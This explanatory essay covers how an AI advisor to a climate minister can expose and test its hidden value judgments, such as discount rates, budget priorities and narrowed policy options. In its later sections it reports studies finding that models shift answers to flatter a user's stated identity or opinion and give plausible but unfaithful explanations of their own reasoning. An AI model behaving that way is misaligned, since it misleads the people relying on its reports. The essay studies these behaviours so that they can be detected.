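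The limits are also for the whole planet, while a minister governs one country. The boundary for nitrogen that people take from the air, mostly for fertiliser, is 62 million tonnes a year. If the invented country has 1 per cent of the world's people and 2 per cent of its farmland, its share is 620,000 tonnes by population or 1.24 million by farmland. If it uses a million tonnes, it exceeds its share by population but not by farmland. The 2015 update warned that the framework was not designed to be divided among countries. Researchers have divided it anyway, often by giving each person an equal share, which is defensible but rests on a principle of fairness rather than on evidence about nitrogen.

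An AI advisor that uses such a limit should state the level of risk, the reference state and who chose them. For CO2, it could write: "I have ruled out plans that leave more than 350 ppm of CO2 in the air in 2150. I chose that date myself. A group of 29 scientists proposed the 350 ppm limit in 2009 to keep the planet close to the conditions of the past 11,700 years. They set it where the risk starts to rise, at about 1 °C of warming. The limit is stricter than the Paris Agreement." The advisor should then repeat the analysis with a limit of 450 ppm and list any plans that pass only at the higher limit. If the Rapid plan is one of them, the minister can decide whether the extra risk is acceptable.

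## Test the AI advisor for its own default values

In the last example, the AI advisor told the minister that it had chosen the year 2150 itself. Language models often make such choices without saying so. If the minister asks what a tonne of CO2 costs society and doesn't name a discount rate, the model still gives a number. Default values are the value judgments a model uses when the user doesn't supply any, and usually nobody chose them with the minister's decision in mind.

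### Where the defaults come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and it picks up assumptions that are common there. For example, according to Tol, published estimates of the social cost of carbon assume too much impatience and underestimate the total damage from climate change. A model that learned from these papers could repeat both assumptions, which would make its own estimate of the cost too low.

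Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth First, Care Second?* that training on human feedback can then bring in the raters' own values. They gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit and asked only for a choice between two options. All three models consistently favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection with others, although the instructions stated no preference.

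Developers also write rules for their models, such as to treat certain topics cautiously. Finally, the user's wording can affect the answer, so a minister who asks about "destroying mining jobs" may get a different answer from one who asks about "phasing out coal". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests this kind of effect by varying contested terms, loaded premises and information about the user.

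Users don't choose most of an AI advisor's default values. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) warns that people who treat a model's answers as neutral information may adopt those values without realizing it.

### What 31 models say a tonne of CO2 costs

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with the German public, using 17 statements about environmental worries and beliefs from a 2024 survey of 2,552 people. One statement was that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the environment's sake. Nineteen models scored as more environmentally minded than the average German on both worry and beliefs, and four scored lower on both. But 22 of the 31 were within one standard deviation of the German average, so most models were only modestly greener than the public.

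Kunkel and colleagues also asked the models what a tonne of CO2 costs society and, separately, what it should cost, requiring a single number with no explanation. Most answers lay between €50 and €200. The German Environment Agency, where two of the researchers work, uses a figure of €300 with a pure time preference of 1 per cent. Eleven models gave answers of up to about €100, close to the price of European Union carbon permits, which averaged €73 in 2025. Most models' figures for the cost to society were equal to or higher than their figures for what a tonne should cost. The researchers suggest that "should" may bring in other considerations, such as social trade-offs.

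The first question looks factual and the second looks like a question about values, but any answer to the first implies a discount rate. Suppose, to keep things simple, that all the damage comes in 50 years. An answer of €100 then fits any of these combinations:

| Damage in 50 years | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 1.4% | €100 |
| €710 | 4% | €100 |
| €1,150 | 5% | €100 |

Someone who sees only the €100 can't tell which discount rate it is based on, or whether it gives extra weight to losses in poor countries. The model may not have calculated anything and may have repeated a permit price, which depends on how many permits governments issue and how much it costs companies to cut emissions. Anyone who uses that price as the cost of the damage implicitly accepts some discount rate, even if the model didn't use one.

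The carbon prices are also the weakest part of the study. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading too much into them, because models handle large numbers badly. When they asked about money for preserving ecosystems, the same model's answers could differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions. The carbon prices were only weakly related to the models' environmental attitudes, so a minister can't assume that a model with green attitudes will put a high price on carbon.

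*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tried to measure models' patience directly, using a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. The answers give a number k, such that a reward arriving in D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its full value. For models without an assigned role, k was between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. At these values, $100 in 30 days is worth $93 to $95 now to the models and $72 to people.

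Even a k of 0.0016, which makes the models look very patient, takes 37 per cent off the value of a reward due in a year, far more than any rate in the climate debate would. A model's answers about small sums are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat damage in 2100. A model may also have no single discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between earlier and later rewards didn't fit consistent discounting.

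### Green attitudes and missing options

An advisor's defaults also affect which options it mentions. Hamish van der Ven and his students at the University of British Columbia asked four chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. His UBC Magazine article, *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, reports that the chatbots mostly proposed cautious measures such as cleaner technology and public education. They avoided radical ideas such as giving up endless economic growth, and blamed governments far more often than businesses or investors.

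An earlier study by Danilo Urzedo and others found that ChatGPT's advice on restoring damaged ecosystems was similarly narrow. They asked it 30 questions, 1,000 times each. Trees made up almost 92 per cent of the plant types it mentioned, although planting trees in grasslands and savannahs can do harm, according to CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*. Only 7 per cent of the answers used evidence from poorer countries.

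Both studies tested models now several generations old, but a larger test of newer models points to the same conclusion. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models to describe the best or most promising climate solution in one sentence. They put each of 64 versions of this request to each model 50 times, collecting 92,800 answers. For eight model families, they compared the "base" model, which has only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants.

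The later training made renewable energy much more common in the answers. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times as high for a large assistant model as for a small base model. If renewables appeared in 5 per cent of the small base model's answers, for example, they would appear in about 70 per cent of the large assistant model's. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. In one example, a base model's answer was to transform society, while the assistant version's was to use renewable energy with carbon capture and storage.

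Peter and colleagues also tested low-cost versions of newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano. These models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the older assistants, but still rarely mentioned economic or political alternatives. Asking them to first brainstorm widely varied solutions helped only a little.

These results don't show that the assistants' answers were worse. Any one-sentence answer has to leave out nearly everything, and a base model's mix of ideas isn't a standard of good advice. The later training also doesn't always favour cautious ideas. When the researchers repeated the test with poverty and homelessness, the training made universal basic income, a major policy change, more common in the answers. But if a few similar models advise many ministries, those ministries could all miss the same options.

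This is compatible with the finding that many models are greener than the public, because the studies measured different things. In the survey, models judged statements, such as the claim that people can solve environmental problems only by fundamentally reorganising the economy. A model can agree with that claim when shown it and still never raise the idea itself. In the invented country, an advisor might rate the Insulation plan highly if the minister described it, but leave it off its own list.

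### How four models divide a welfare budget

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tested the models' value judgments on a decision closer to a minister's work. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets. The instructions stated the total budget and described the country's main problems. The table compares the models' average with typical European spending.

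| Area | Models' average | Typical European share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% in Spain, 14.1% in Germany | 40–45% |
| Health | about 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | about 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8.7% in Spain, 8.2% in Germany | 1–3% |

Part of the gap arises because the European shares don't include education, which the models had to fund from the same total. But even if the models had given a quarter of Spain's budget to education, pensions would make up only about 20 per cent of the rest.

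Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That is plausible, but the instructions may have contributed, because they mentioned housing problems in both countries, though they also mentioned ageing in both. It is also unclear whether the models made a factual mistake, by not knowing how much pensions cost, or a value judgment, by knowing the cost and still choosing to spend the money on housing. The real budget doesn't show what a country should spend either, because much of it follows from promises that earlier governments made to pensioners.

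The models also differed from each other. Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent of the Spanish budget, while GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent. A model's country of origin was a poor predictor of its priorities, since the most similar pair was Claude, from the United States, and DeepSeek, from China. Only Claude changed its priorities much between Spain and Germany.

An advisor's default values can influence its users. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and others in which people divided a budget among four government sectors before and after talking to a politically biased model. Participants moved towards the model's position, even when it conflicted with their own politics.

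### Telling a model to weigh the long term

A minister who worries about short-sighted advice might tell the AI advisor to give more weight to the future. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested the effect of this kind of instruction on models. They used 15 policies and invented profiles of 100 American voters. Experts largely agree on five of the policies, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, and the other ten are contested.

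In one condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote. In the other, it judged what would be good for the voter. In one version of this second condition, it scored the benefit of a "yes" and a "no" vote from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores for each vote as

U = u<sub>0</sub> + αu<sub>1</sub> + α²u<sub>2</sub> + … + α⁵u<sub>5</sub>,

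where u<sub>0</sub> is the score for the first five years and α is the weight of each period relative to the one before. The vote with the higher total won. An α of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 2 per cent a year, and an α of 0.5 to about 15 per cent.

Suppose a model scores "yes" at 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 80, and "no" at 60 throughout. With α at 0.5, "no" wins by 118 to 96, but with α at 0.9, "yes" wins by 284 to 281.

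Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without a voter profile. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies matched that view.

| Model | When predicting the vote | When giving most weight to long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The shift was largest for voters who disagreed with the models. Republican voters' predicted votes matched the models' views 19 per cent of the time, but the match rose to nearly 62 per cent when the models judged those voters' long-term interests instead. For Democrats, it fell from 92 to 86 per cent.

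On the policies where experts agree, most models also moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. This shift may be a benefit of long-term thinking, but the models' own views matched the experts' on all five policies, so the experiment can't show whether the models followed the evidence or their defaults.

Some of the shift may be justified, since people do vote against their own long-term interests. But the voters were invented, so nobody could ask them whether the models had judged their interests correctly. The result also shows a limit to making one value explicit, because the researchers chose α openly but the scores for each period still came from the model. Similarly, a minister who sets the discount rate at 2 per cent decides how much the future counts, while the advisor still makes its own assumptions about what would be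 good for people in the future.

### When the answer depends on who asks

Models can also adapt their answers to the user's views, which researchers call sycophancy. Kunkel and colleagues gave three models survey questions preceded by sentences such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation." These sentences moved the models' position on two scales from 0 to 10, one for worry and one for beliefs, by an average of 0.7 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

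Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the effects of users' stated opinions and political identities separately. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about American policy, including energy policy. Some prompts described the user as belonging to a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", and others included a personal opinion. Three models, including two of the 13 being tested, scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

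All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that reacted most to identity tended to react least to stated opinions. For Kimi K2.5, changing the user's group from left to right moved the score by 15.8 points, but a stated opinion moved it 5.2 points the opposite way. For Llama 3.3, identity moved the score by 4.6 points and opinion by 10.3. Someone who tested Kimi only with stated opinions could wrongly conclude that it doesn't flatter users.

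Identity effects may also be harder to notice. When prompts included no information about the user, the scoring models classified 18 per cent of answers as treating one side as the only defensible one. This rose to 38 per cent when the user gave an opinion, but only to 30 per cent when the user gave an identity. In a small check, the models' classifications matched people's only moderately well. The prompts asked for opinions, so the study doesn't show that factual estimates would move as much.

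An advisor may be able to infer a user's identity without being told. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) examines how earlier conversations affect a model's explanations of ten political topics, including climate change. An advisor that remembers months of a minister's messages may have many clues to the minister's identity.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that models' answers to political questionnaires depend more on the prompt than on the model. Any single questionnaire, including the German one, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will answer a minister.

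### Why the advisor's own explanation isn't enough

Asking the advisor which values it used is the easiest test, but its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by producing words that fit the text so far, including any answer it has already given. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the model's actual decision process and "plausible" if it only sounds reasonable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) applies this distinction to models' reports about their own states.

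*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and various smaller amounts sooner. When the user asked how it knew its answer, the model replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate "commonly observed" in experiments. The explanation is sensible, but the model could have written it without estimating anything.

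*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to check a model's explanation of its answer. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and calls this generous. The tester then adds that Jordan did it "secretly". If the verdict changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The minister can do the same by adding "I represent the miners' union" to a question about the Rapid plan. If the advisor's estimate falls and its explanation mentions only engineering problems, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

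A model's explanations can still help predict what it will do in other cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading them corrected between 11 and 37 per cent of the predictions that were wrong without them. Bigger models may also explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

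*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested this even more directly by training models to make choices that gave certain weights to different features, then asking them to report the weights. It concluded that models can describe such processes. The minister has no list of the true weights behind an advisor's carbon price to check an explanation against, so the explanation is best used to suggest what to test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the answer, so the minister should ask for the answer both with and without one.

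### A routine for testing the advisor

The minister's staff should first ask the same question roughly ten times, each time in a new conversation with memory switched off. The answers will vary even if nothing else changes. DeepSeek's six budgets for Spain, for example, gave health from 7 to 24 per cent. A later change in the answers matters only if it is clearly larger than this normal variation.

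They can then ask for a number and its assumptions in separate conversations, so that the advisor can't fit the assumptions to the number. Suppose it says in one conversation that a tonne of CO2 costs €60, and in another recommends a discount rate of 2 per cent. The current DICE model gives $176 at that rate, and comes close to €60 only at rates between 3 and 4 per cent. Either the advisor assumes much less damage than DICE or it didn't use the rate it recommends. Economists similarly distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

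The staff can then change one value at a time. In DICE, raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the cost of a tonne to about a fifteenth. If the same change lowers the advisor's figure only from €60 to €55, the advisor is probably repeating a familiar number, and the staff should ask for a calculation they can inspect. They can test constraints in the same way. The Rapid plan causes 60,000 sudden job losses, so raising the cap from 50,000 to 70,000 should make it feasible. If the advisor still rejects the plan, some other constraint is excluding it, and the staff need to find out which.

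The staff should also vary the user's identity and opinion separately. The table shows invented results for the question "If the government tried to close the mines within ten years, what is the chance that it would succeed?"

| What the user adds | Answers in ten runs | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66–73% | The normal variation |
| "I work for the miners' union" | 48–55% | The user's identity affects a factual estimate |
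| "I think the closures are a mistake" | 65–72% | A stated opinion has no clear effect |

If the user explains what matters to them, the advisor can reasonably change its recommendation, but it shouldn't change its estimate of how likely the mine closures are to succeed, because the facts about the mines don't depend on who is asking.

To look for missing options, the staff can ask which excluded plan comes closest to passing and what rules it out. With the original cap, the advisor should answer that the Rapid plan comes closest and exceeds the cap by 10,000 job losses. The staff should then describe an option the advisor didn't list, such as the Insulation plan, and ask whether it meets every constraint. If the advisor agrees, the constraints weren't the reason for leaving it out. Since a general request to brainstorm helps only a little, the staff should name the kinds of options they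 want, such as lower energy demand or payments from abroad.

Finally, they should repeat the tests with models from different developers. If one model puts the chance of success at 70 per cent and another at 40, the minister knows that at least one estimate depends on something the other doesn't, and can ask for the evidence behind each. Agreement is less informative, because models learn from much of the same text. All four models in the budget study gave pensions far less than real governments do, and a fifth might have done the same. The staff should also compare the answers with a source outside the models, such as a published calculation that states its discount rate, and repeat the tests whenever a developer updates its model.

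## Write the advice so that its values can be seen and changed

The minister's staff need a long routine of tests because the advisor's answers don't show which values they depend on. The advisor could spare them much of that work by giving every answer five parts:

1. a conditional claim, of the form "if these assumptions and values are granted, then this follows"
2. the few value choices that would change the verdict
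3. the result under each of those choices
4. the options it left out, and why
5. the people who have the authority to choose

The conditional form lets an advisor use a value without endorsing it. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, calls this presupposing a goal rather than promoting it. "The country should protect its miners" promotes a goal. "If no more than 50,000 people may lose their jobs suddenly, none of these three plans meets the target without large-scale removal" only presupposes one, and someone who would accept 60,000 job losses can still agree with that statement. Carrier also allows policymakers to commission advice on reaching a goal they have set. If parliament voted for the cap on job losses, the advisor can apply the cap as long as it names parliament as the source.

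A model may contain far too many choices for an advisor to state each one as a condition. Carrier suggests stating the general principles behind them, for example that it is better to overestimate a side effect than to underestimate it. Unlike Winsberg, Carrier thinks analysts can usually identify the values in a model. Nordhaus, for example, made the discount rate in his model adjustable after the dispute with Stern and labelled a low setting "Stern-discounting". But a discount rate is an easy value to expose because it is a single number that economists already argue about.

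*On economic modeling of carbon dioxide removal* (Hollnaicher, 2022) proposes instead that modellers make most of the small judgments, because they understand them best, and return the most influential ones to policymakers and the public. To divide the work this way, an advisor needs a way to tell which judgments are influential.

### Finding the choices that change the verdict

The advisor can change one assumption at a time and note when its verdict changes. Suppose it has considered only the Gradual, Rapid and Cushioned plans and concluded that the country can't meet its target without large-scale removal.

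| Assumption | Starting value | Values to try | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on sudden job losses | 50,000 | 20,000 to 100,000 | Yes, at 60,000 |
| Plans considered | Gradual, Rapid, Cushioned | Add the Insulation plan | Yes |
| Chance of success required | 50% | 50% to 90% | No |
| Discount rate | 2% | 1% to 5% | No |

The first two rows belong in the answer, along with the point at which the verdict changes. "The verdict changes if you would accept 60,000 sudden job losses" is much more informative to the minister than "the results are sensitive to labour-market assumptions". The discount rate needs only half a sentence here because the analysis has no cost ceiling, but it would need more if the minister had asked which plan is cheapest.

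The third row shows a weakness of changing one assumption at a time. The required chance of success makes no difference while the cap excludes the Rapid plan, but it matters once the minister raises the cap to 60,000. The Rapid plan has a 70 per cent chance of success, so it would fail again if the minister required 80 per cent. The advisor should therefore also change assumptions in pairs. With ten assumptions and two alternative values for each, there are 20 single changes and 180 pairs, which is manageable if the model runs quickly. Trying every combination would take 59,049 runs. Testing pairs still misses a verdict that changes only when three assumptions change together.

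Somebody also has to decide how far to vary each assumption. If the advisor tried caps only up to 55,000, the cap would seem to make no difference. For a value, a reasonable range covers the positions people in the debate hold, such as the caps that different parties in parliament have proposed. For a factual assumption, such as how fast factories can build heat pumps, the range should come from evidence. The answer should distinguish values from factual assumptions, because the minister can choose a cap but needs to find out how fast the factories can build.

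### Mapping whole pathways

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, argue that advisors should also help people reconsider their goals. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they think nobody can judge a goal properly without knowing what reaching it would involve. In their hypothetical example, policymakers tax carbon and subsidise renewable energy to stay below 2 °C as cheaply as possible. Farmers respond by growing far more crops for energy, and the change in land use releases greenhouse gases and raises food prices. Policymakers who learn this may add food security to their goals, look for other means, or even revise the 2 °C target.

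Edenhofer and Kowarsch call researchers mapmakers and policymakers navigators. In their method, researchers first define the problem with the people it affects. They then work out several pathways, each with its own goals and means, and trace their consequences, including side effects. The public debates the pathways, and the government chooses a policy, which may not match any of them exactly. Finally, researchers check what the policy did and use the findings in the next assessment.

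An AI advisor that followed this method would describe several plans to the minister instead of giving a single verdict on carbon removal. It might say that the Gradual plan protects mining towns but will need a lot of farmland in forty years, while the Insulation plan saves that farmland but requires builders to work in most of the country's homes within a decade. A minister who had thought only about miners and money might then start to care about farmland too. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also argue that when advisors show several pathways, politicians can no longer defend their favourite by claiming that science left them no choice.

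Researchers can't map every pathway, so someone has to choose which ones to study. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called "the definition of the alternatives" the "supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other affected people to help choose the pathways, and the pathways to reflect values that people disagree about. This shifts some of the researchers' power to whoever is invited.

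The work is also slow and needs many disciplines. Researchers know little about the side effects of climate policies that governments have already introduced, and some governments don't want anyone to evaluate theirs. With an AI system, collecting and comparing studies could take much less work, but the system can't report studies that nobody has done. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think rough estimates can still be useful, and an AI advisor can offer some if it labels them as its own.

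They say that the IPCC's working group on emission cuts, which Edenhofer co-chaired, already used this approach to some extent. Its 2014 report explored several levels of ambition instead of recommending one. But Hollnaicher found that the report's modelling results all used discount rates of at least 5 per cent, so governments could compare several temperature targets but not several views of how much future people matter.

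To fix this, Hollnaicher adopts two norms from Carrier: make value choices explicit, and study a diverse range of them. Both are meant to support public deliberation, the third element of the proposal. Modellers would produce some pathways that strongly favour people alive now, some that favour them slightly or not at all, and some that favour future people. As well as changing the discount rate, modellers would have to limit carbon removal in some pathways, because otherwise the model could still leave much of the work to later generations.

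Considering a wider range of values can overturn results that seemed to be facts. Earlier studies found that limiting carbon removal makes a climate target much more expensive. Hollnaicher cites a study by Riahi and others that used a discount rate of 2 per cent and found lower long-term costs with less reliance on removal. An AI advisor that tells the minister "avoiding removal costs more" should therefore state the discount rate and the period the claim covers.

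Some modellers have started to publish their value judgments. *Techno-economics and value judgments of modeling biochar production for carbon removal* (Dorndorf, Hagemann and colleagues, 2026) presents them alongside the technical and economic assumptions for REMIND, a large integrated assessment model. People who want advice to include several viewpoints still disagree about how to organise such advice. Bschir and Lohse's *On Elephants and Octopuses* contrasts their "integrative" model with the philosopher Stephen John's "representative" one.

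### Trade-off curves for donated livers

Analysts outside climate research have also shown people a range of choices without recommending one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study of how American hospitals could share donated livers. Sharing them over a wide area gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but long journeys cost more and can damage the organs. Dimitris Bertsimas and others used historical transplant data to simulate hundreds of versions of the sharing rule. One version ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital.

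For each version, the analysts recorded the number of deaths, regional differences in access, how far livers travelled, and how transplants were divided among patients with more and less severe illness. They plotted these outcomes against each other. The table uses invented figures for just two of the outcomes to show how such a curve works.

| Rule | Deaths a year | Gap in access between regions (percentage points) |
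|---|---|---|
| No distance penalty | 1,050 | 5 |
| Small penalty | 1,000 | 9 |
| Large penalty | 980 | 20 |
| Fixed local zones | 1,020 | 22 |

The rule with fixed local zones is worse than the small penalty on both measures, so the analysts can drop it without taking a view on fairness. The other three lie on the trade-off curve, where improving one measure makes the other worse. Moving from the large penalty to the small one loses 20 lives a year and narrows the gap by 11 points. Removing the penalty altogether loses another 50 lives and narrows the gap by only 4 more points. Bertsimas and colleagues left this kind of choice to the policy community. Once people have openly made that value judgment and chosen a rule, a computer can apply it to every liver.

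Someone still has to decide what the curve measures, and the table above can't show whether poorer patients get onto the waiting list at all. The curve also doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. If one rule saved 100 more lives than another but widened the gap by a hundredth of a point, both would be on the curve, although almost everyone would prefer the first.

Wang argues that AI systems built to find the best option can't recognise a hard choice. A system that combines all the measures into one score will always find a winner or a tie, but people facing a hard choice may have neither. Suppose a minister has no preference between the small and large penalties. If the minister regarded them as equally good, saving one extra life under the large penalty would settle the matter. If it doesn't, the minister didn't regard them as equal. An advisor that ranks such options should therefore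 say when the ranking depends entirely on the weights it used.

All four plans in the invented country lie on the curve for cost and sudden job losses. An advisor could show the minister the whole curve and explain that the Insulation plan costs €10 billion more than the Rapid plan but causes 30,000 fewer sudden job losses. The minister then sees the trade-off without working out the shadow price of a cap.

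### Choosing when people disagree about the discount rate

Ministers often have to choose a policy before people agree on a discount rate. Charles Manski and two co-authors suggest a rule for this called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy would have cost at the same discount rate. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret, across the discount rates being considered, is smallest. The table gives an invented example in which the costs include emission cuts and climate damage.

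| Policy | Cost at a low rate | Cost at a high rate | Regret at the low rate | Regret at the high rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

At the low rate, the strong policy is best and costs 3, so the weak policy's regret is 10 − 3 = 7. At the high rate, the weak policy is best and costs 2, so the strong policy's regret is 9 − 2 = 7. The middle policy is never the best, but its largest regret is only 2, so a minister who follows the rule chooses it.

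In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied the rule to seven discount rates from 1 to 7 per cent and six climate models. They compared doing nothing with the best policy for each of the 42 combinations of rate and model. They did this for nine combinations of the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, and each time the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a discount rate of 2 per cent. They hope people with opposing values could accept such a policy, because it limits how bad the choice can look to any of them.

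The minimax regret rule is itself a value choice. The minister could instead give each rate a weight and choose the policy with the lowest average cost. In the invented example, that is the weak policy if the low rate's weight is below 25 per cent, and the strong policy if it is above 83 per cent. Minimax regret ignores such weights, so a view that almost nobody holds can affect the result as much as one that nearly everyone shares.

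The range of rates is another value choice. Suppose someone adds an even lower rate, at which the weak, middle and strong policies cost 30, 12 and 4. The largest regrets become 26, 8 and 7, and the rule now selects the strong policy. DeCanio and colleagues left out a rate of zero because their model has no solution there. That is a sound technical reason, but the omission also excludes the view of people who think, on ethical grounds, that the rate should be zero.

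Even the way they measure regret matters. With their middle settings for costs and damage, doing nothing costs more than the best policy by about 0.3 per cent of the present value of future world output at a 5 per cent discount rate, and by about 38.5 per cent at a 1 per cent rate. Doing nothing therefore causes much larger regrets at low rates, which probably helps to explain why the chosen rate was near the bottom of the range.

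DeCanio and colleagues calculated how much warming the chosen policy would allow. Their results are a real example of varying assumptions until a verdict changes. The table gives peak warming above the 1900–10 level if the most sensitive of the six climate models is right.

| Cost of cutting emissions | Low damage | Middle damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 °C | 1.1 °C | 0.9 °C |
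| Middle | 1.8 °C | 1.6 °C | 1.3 °C |
| High | 2.7 °C | 2.2 °C | 1.9 °C |

An advisor who started from the middle of the table and changed only the damage estimate would conclude that the estimate doesn't affect whether warming stays below 2 °C. Raising the cost of cuts does change the result, but the advisor would have to change both to discover that the damage estimate also matters when that cost is high.

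These results also depend on the assumption that governments can cut emissions by more than the world emits, which means taking CO2 out of the air. DeCanio and colleagues call such scenarios speculative. An advisor that cites the policy as evidence that the world can stay below 2 °C must say that it relies on speculative carbon removal, since the minister asked about removal.

### The sample claim as a full answer

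An AI advisor could rewrite the sample claim, "Holding warming below 2 °C without large-scale carbon removal is not feasible," as follows. The results in this illustration are invented.

> I assumed that all governments cooperate from next year and spend at most 3 per cent of world GDP, and that energy demand follows present trends. Under these assumptions, I found no pathway with a two-thirds chance of staying below 2 °C until 2100 that adds less than 1 billion tonnes a year to today's carbon removal. I did find one if governments spend 5 per cent, and another at 3 per cent if energy demand falls by a quarter by 2040, partly because people drive and fly less. Accepting an even chance of success, or changing the discount rate from 1 to 5 per cent, made no difference. I left out payments from rich to poor countries because I found no study that tested them. I chose the 3 per cent limit and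 the two-thirds chance, and you can ask for others. Parliament decides what your country spends, but no single government can decide what the world spends.

| Original claim | Rewritten answer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Names nobody who would act | "All governments", from next year until 2100 | The minister can see that the claim isn't about one country |
| "Large-scale" | At least 1 billion tonnes a year more than today | The world already removes over 2 billion tonnes a year, mostly with forests |
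| "Is not feasible" | "I found no pathway", with conditions | A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof that something is impossible |
| States no values | A spending limit and a fall in energy demand, with the result for each | The minister can see which choices would change the verdict |
| Doesn't mention other options | Names payments between countries as untested | Leaving something out isn't the same as testing and rejecting it |
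| Doesn't say who chooses | Separates the advisor's defaults from parliament's powers | The minister knows what to change and whom to ask |

The answer mentions that people would drive and fly less because the second pathway would otherwise seem to have no drawbacks. It addresses the discount rate because anyone who follows climate economics would wonder about it. The answer is about ten times as long as the original claim but takes only a minute to read. It is incomplete because the advisor also chose the figure of 1 billion tonnes and doesn't say what would happen at 2 billion. The advisor should attach a list of its sources and remaining assumptions for the staff to check.

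### How disclosure can fail

An advisor that tries to be open may list so many caveats that nobody reads them. Hollnaicher warns that full documentation of an IAM can overwhelm both modellers and users, and may still not reveal the values behind the numbers. The advisor can include in its answer only the choices that change the verdict and put the rest in an appendix. Fourie and colleagues similarly propose that people disclose more about their use of a language model when it contributed to the substance of a policy than when it only corrected the grammar. However, a short list suits only the question asked. An assumption about river water may not affect whether a plan meets the 2 °C target, but it matters a great deal to someone who fishes in the river.

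An advisor can also make the opposite mistake of presenting settled facts as matters of opinion. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) compares two American reports from 2025. The National Academies concluded that greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare, but did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions. A report for the Department of Energy, by five scientists known as contrarians, emphasised that cost and played down the damage. Manski objects that neither report weighed the costs against the damage, and criticises the National Academies for including no contrarian researchers on their committee.

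The first objection is good if a minister wants to use either report to choose a policy. But the National Academies had been asked a yes-or-no question, and the government's legal power to regulate these gases had rested on the answer. The second objection is weaker. Whether people are causing global warming is a question for evidence, and an AI advisor that gave both sides equal space would mislead the minister. The advisor should show the results of different values side by side, but discuss rival factual claims in proportion to the evidence for them. Someone must still judge which facts are settled. If the advisor treats too much as settled, it will hide uncertainty about questions such as how much economic damage each degree of warming will do.

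An advisor may also choose which values to show based on what it infers the user wants. If the minister appears to dislike public spending, it might show results only for tight budgets. Developers can reduce this risk by having the advisor show every user the same set of value positions, plus the user's own. But the advisor can still favour a position by putting it first or describing it more warmly. The staff can catch some of this by varying the user's identity, as in the earlier tests.

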